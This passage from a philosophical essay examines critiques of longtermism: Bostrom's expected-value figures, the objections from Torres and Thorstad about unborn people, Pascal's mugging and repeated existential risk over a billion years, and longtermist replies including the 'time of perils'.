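A president who simply maximizes expected value can still refuse to attack, because a nuclear assault could itself make a war that ends humanity more likely. On Bostrom's conservative estimate, with 80 million people killed, the attack is worse than doing nothing once the risk it adds exceeds

10⁻⁶ − (8 × 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁶) = 0.992 × 10⁻⁶

The one in a million comes from the lunatic's weapon, and the 80 million victims account for the difference between 1 and 0.992. Those deaths change the president's decision only if the risk added by the attack falls between those two figures. If the attack somehow added no risk, the president would have to go ahead with it.

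Torres answers this kind of defence in a dispute about Beckstead. Balwit had defended Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries by pointing out that it applies only when other things are equal, and that in practice donations go further in poor countries. Torres replies that a theory that tells us in principle to kill babies has "gone seriously wrong", even if "contingent reasons" mean that we should never actually do it. The same objection applies to the Germany example, where the maximizer gets the right answer for a reason that has almost nothing to do with the Germans.

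This is a strong objection to pure maximizers and no objection to Häggström, who in the end relies on an absolute limit. Greaves and MacAskill are somewhere in between. Their appeal to near-absolute constraints survives it, but their confidence that a harmless alternative almost always exists is a contingent reason of just the sort Torres means. (It is also true. A real president would presumably call the German police.)

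Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* (2021), an earlier reply to the short book, treats the case as a classic objection to every form of consequentialism. Belfield adds that it is an odd accusation against people who give such high priority to peace and disarmament. The objection is old, but it applies much sooner with Bostrom's numbers.

### When causes compete for the same money

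Side constraints don't settle the complaint about neglect. In the forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category*, one commenter distinguishes "harm by omission", which people choosing causes can legitimately debate, from the risk of contributing to active harm. Anyone who reads the figure as a ranking of priorities accepts much of Torres's complaint about harm by omission.

A donor who follows Bostrom's figure and gives to AI safety instead of buying bed nets breaks no side constraint, so the rule that protects the people of Germany does not protect a child who goes without a net.

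Balwit calls such choices painful and says that every altruist faces them. A climate activist, for example, also passes over people who are hungry today. She notes that some longtermist work, such as preparing for pandemics, helps people now. She also mentions the argument that the risk in the next few decades is high enough to justify the work for the sake of people already alive. That argument may well be right, but a donor who gives for that reason doesn't need Bostrom's figure, which consists almost entirely of people not yet conceived.

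Vaden Masrani, in *Against Longtermism*, fears that by "fiddling with the numbers" people could use the reasoning to "squash funding for any charitable cause whatsoever". Torres, who cites Masrani, thought effective altruists were already moving from global poverty towards longtermism and that poor people would "get left behind once again". Torres gives no figures for the shift, but a donor who followed the sum would move money from global poverty to longtermism, as Torres feared.

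The argument also extends beyond private donations. Greaves and MacAskill consider how society should divide its resources between the far future and the near one, and conclude that we should do "a lot more" for the far future, although Balwit says longtermists aren't asking where all of society's resources should go. Greaves and MacAskill allow that there may be a cap on how much sacrifice morality can require, but doubt that society is anywhere near it. Such a cap would limit only what the givers have to give up, so it wouldn't help the people who would otherwise have received the money.

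A principle that limits adding up benefits across people might help them. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit how far small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one, and that longtermists would do better to argue against those views than to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill object that rejecting such addition would imply that people need not act in at least some cases where they clearly ought to. For example, a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could offer any particular person only a tiny expected benefit, and so can a voter. In a note, Greaves and MacAskill thank an anonymous referee for pointing out that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and they concede that the examples are "perhaps relevantly dissimilar" to a choice between the near future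 and the far one.

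## Disputes over the figure itself: unborn people, tiny probabilities and repeated risk

Most of the argument so far has assumed that Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives is correct. Torres doesn't accept the figure, because nearly all of those lives belong to people who may never exist. Thorstad doesn't accept it either, though he doesn't reject any of Bostrom's moral assumptions.

### Whether an unborn person is a loss

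Commenting on Balwit's reply in 2021, Torres described a hypothetical person, Jack, who could have been born two decades earlier but never will be, because the egg and sperm that would have produced him are gone. Nobody grieves for Jack, and Torres puts the death of a best friend "in an entirely different universe" from Jack's non-birth. On Bostrom's assumptions, and leaving aside the survivors' grief, the two losses are equal if the lives would have been equally long and good.

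The trolley case in the same comments puts numbers on the intuition. Five people will never be born unless someone diverts the trolley onto one living person, and hardly anyone would divert it. Part of that reluctance may come from a ban on killing, though, so the case doesn't isolate what Torres wants to test. A rescue case would test it better. If we had to choose between pulling one person off the track and ensuring that five extra people are born next century, most of us would presumably save the person on the track, and no side constraint would explain that choice.

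Torres's concern for future people is conditional on their existing. Torres writes that if there are people in 5,000 years, they shouldn't have to deal with our nuclear waste. This concern adds nothing to Bostrom's sum, which counts people who will exist only if we avoid extinction.

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit (2021) asks readers to imagine everyone on Earth discovering that they are sterile. People who wanted children would suffer, but she sees "some additional badness" in there being nobody left to laugh at a joke or look at a painting. Torres replied, "No, there wouldn't", and claimed that most philosophers would probably agree. The example is hard to judge because sterility is so awful for the people who have it that one can't easily set their misery aside and see whether anything else is bad.

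A later paper, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025), gives a cleaner case, in which a superintelligent AI uses good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process, so there is nothing bad about this voluntary extinction. On a further-loss view, the absence of everything that would have come later is also bad. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, whom Torres quotes, held such a view and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

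Torres is an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". They want to prevent a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, and they think extinction would bring a despair that smaller disasters don't, because nobody could take comfort in knowing it wasn't the end of the world. The qualifications are in a footnote, where Torres expresses sympathy with some further-loss views and with arguments that humanity's disappearance would be an improvement, though they reject that conclusion. This is softer than the 2021 comments, which called unborn people "figments of our imagination". Torres gives no number for how much worse an empty world would be, if it is worse in some respect.

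Balwit also argues, rightly, that every theory in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, has highly counterintuitive results, so one strange implication can't refute the total view. On the total view, a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. But if it is no loss when a happy person is never born, it is awkward to explain why creating a child who will only suffer would be wrong, since that child is just as hypothetical beforehand.

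Still, the fact that every theory has embarrassing results is not evidence for the theory Bostrom's figure depends on. He assumes that creating happy people has value, which Torres denies, and Balwit's example of a sterile world will mostly persuade people who already agree with her. Even Thorstad thinks that neutrality about creating happy people may win "against even astronomical numbers", since zero times any number is zero. This dispute therefore helps Torres reject the figure, but it doesn't support the sacrifice reading, which is about what follows for someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions.

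### Muggers and one-in-a-billion chances

Even if unborn people count in full, it is odd to let a minute chance of an enormous payoff outweigh a certain good. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fabulous reward. You are almost sure he is lying, but however small a chance you give his promise, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Bostrom published a version in 2009, in which the mugger gets the wallet. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the general view that, for any certain good and any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.

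Bostrom's larger figure, which assumes a 1% chance of 10⁵² lives and a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk, looks a lot like the mugger's offer. The figure of a hundred million lives is harder to dismiss that way, because it assumes a reduction in risk of one in a hundred million. That is roughly the chance that a single vote decides a large national election, and few people think that voters have fallen for such an offer.

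Belfield, in *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, argues that longtermists don't need the claims about tiny cuts in risk, because the real numbers are bigger. He grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" and calls the claims philosophically robust but very counterintuitive. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1–10%. If that lowered the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million people alive today, and the argument would not need to count unborn people.

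The compiler of the syllabus where Belfield had found Torres's book objected in a comment that this mixes up the size of the risk, the effect of a big policy and the effect of anything a donor can actually do. Donors can't buy an arms-control regime, but they can perhaps make one 1–5% more likely by spending $50 million. If the regime would cut the risk by one percentage point, then at the low end of that range $50 million buys a cut of 10⁻⁴, and a $5,000 donation buys 10⁻⁸, which is Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point. So the tiny numbers come back as soon as an ordinary donor asks what their money does. They are more respectable in this form, however, because the donor's chance is small as a result of paying for only a ten-thousandth of a project that, as a whole, has an appreciable chance of working. The mugger, by contrast, is no more likely to keep his promise if ten thousand people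 pay him.

Torres didn't address this in responding to Belfield. In a forum comment apparently about Belfield's post, Torres, writing as philosophytorres, complained that "Virtually every point here misrepresents what I wrote" and that the post attacked straw men. The discussion underneath turned to personal accusations, and in May 2021 the moderators banned Torres for a year.

Torres did discuss probabilities that December, in the comments on Balwit. Some physicists speculate that a civilisation could escape the heat death of the universe by tunnelling into another one. Torres argues that if there is any chance of this, longtermists should use infinity instead of 10⁵⁴ in their calculations, and that they then face Pascal's wager and not just Pascal's mugging. This is a good objection to the method. Infinity multiplied by either 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰ is still infinity, so the calculation can no longer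 rank a large cut in risk above a small one, or above buying a mosquito net for a child who might grow up to prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives avoids the problem only because he stops that calculation after a billion years on Earth.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan defends the people who hold these views against Torres. Brennan writes that they worry about advanced AI because they expect it soon, and that no significant number of them have reorganised their lives around it while believing it has a one-in-a-billion chance of arriving in the next two centuries. Philosophers in the movement treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox and try to resolve it. This is a convincing description of what motivates people, and Torres offers little against it.

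Brennan's account of how people avoid the worst conclusions is less reassuring. They talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning they follow an argument up to some point and then refuse to go on. Brennan says nobody should commit genocide on a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, because a person who believes such a genocide is justified is far more likely to be mistaken than right. That is sensible, but an expected value calculation already allows for being almost certainly mistaken, and with 10¹⁶ lives at stake the killing can still have the higher expected value, as in the Germany case. Anyone who refuses has to stop multiplying or add a side constraint. Brennan admits it is hard to find a principled place to get off, and that people change the subject when asked how they chose theirs.

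Torres's case against Bostrom's larger figure is stronger than the case for it. Belfield is right that longtermists can argue for much of their work without that figure, but his argument supports their priorities more than it supports Bostrom's calculation.

### A billion years of surviving

Thorstad's objection is to the arithmetic, and he makes it while accepting total utilitarianism and a broadly consequentialist approach. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ has to apply to the total risk over a billion years, because only then does it buy a 10⁻⁸ chance of the whole 10¹⁶ lives. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity has to get through every one of them. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of doing so is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself ten million times. For that chance to be even 10⁻⁸:

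(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, so *r* ≈ 18.42 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 1.84 × 10⁻⁶

(The 18.42 is the natural logarithm of 10⁸. Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, which is slightly too low.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%. Reducing that to 1.84 in a million means making every century about a hundred thousand times safer. Thorstad points out in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that this improvement is enormous, though it sounds minute, and that most of it would have to happen in centuries that people alive today can do little about.

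People now can affect the risk only in this century or the next few. The value of reducing it depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. The table works this out using Bostrom's figure of a billion people, or a billion lives a century.

| Risk in each later century | Chance of lasting a billion years | Expected lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | effectively zero | 50 |
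| 1% | effectively zero | 1,000 |
| 1.84 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 5.4 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 22,000 | 10 million |
| none | certain | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure appears only in the bottom row. If the risk is 20% a century, someone who counts every unborn person in full would value the cut at just 50 lives, because humanity can expect to last only about five centuries, including this one. The middle row supports Bostrom more than Thorstad's presentation suggests. In that row, humanity has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting the full billion years, but it would still last about 54 million years on average, long enough to make the cut worth millions of lives.

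The correction also matters for real spending. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1% would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per future year of life, on the most favourable of their three models. Thorstad reran the model with a total existential risk of 20% a century and let the money affect this century only. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. With a total risk of 1% a century it was $13–50, which made biosecurity cheaper than the charities again. If the risk stays high, the people most alarmed about extinction have the least reason to expect a vast future. Ord's estimate of one in six, which Belfield used to avoid relying on tiny probabilities, then counts against Bostrom's figure.

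Thorstad's argument doesn't help Torres much either. With a 20% existential risk in every later century, the one-in-a-million threat from Häggström's lunatic amounts to an expected loss of 5,000 lives, while the attack on Germany would kill 80 million. The calculation that was supposed to tempt the president to attack therefore favors not attacking.

### Replies to Thorstad

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay the same. They often suppose that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which danger is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, set out the reasons in a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, a post that makes an argument similar to Thorstad's. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and AI systems could enforce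 arms treaties for billions of years. Shulman thinks that civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach such a state if it survives. Even a 1% chance of permanent safety would make Bostrom's reduction in risk worth a million lives.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a direct reply to Thorstad, adds that some dangers come only once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives the transition, that danger may not recur, unlike the danger of nuclear war. The post gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "Just my subjective judgement." A guess is weak support for this figure, because the estimate of how many lives are at stake depends on it. In *Epistemics*, Thorstad calls this style of reply "the nontrivial probability gambit".

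Mathers (2025) started a forum discussion, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, that contains several more replies. Trammell says that others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers before Thorstad wrote them, though the example Trammell works through comes from a different paper. Thorstad also argues that populations may stay small because people have fewer children as they grow richer. Ryan Greenblatt replies that he expects natural selection to raise fertility again eventually, and that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds.

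Leah Pierson, one of the hosts who interviewed Thorstad on a podcast, quotes his answer in the same discussion. He says longtermists keep arguing that their case still holds if they lose a few zeros, when the question is whether it holds after all the losses together. The Earthbound estimate of 10¹⁶ lives illustrates this. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable model, $5,000 for biosecurity cuts this century's risk by about 10⁻¹² at the low end, which multiplied by 10¹⁶ gives 10,000 lives. A 5% chance of lasting safety reduces that to 500. A donor who thinks it only 1% likely that unborn people count as Bostrom supposes, and multiplies by that as well, gets five. Losing one more zero would bring the figure below the one life that $5,000 might save through bed nets.

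The larger estimates of the future population stay large even after heavy discounting. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, finds Thorstad's objections thoughtful but disagrees. In a passage that *Epistemics* quotes, the blogger gives Bostrom's 10⁵² future people a 0.01% chance of being right, cuts the risk by 10⁻²⁰ and still gets 10²⁸ extra lives. A correction of the size Thorstad proposes would still leave an enormous number, but relying on such tiny probabilities brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. Another contributor to the discussion Mathers started quotes the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who had explicitly modelled the uncertainty about long-run risk. Tarsney concluded that longtermists may have to either rely on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious or accept fanaticism. Shulman relies on such empirical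 claims, while Bentham's Bulldog comes close to accepting fanaticism.
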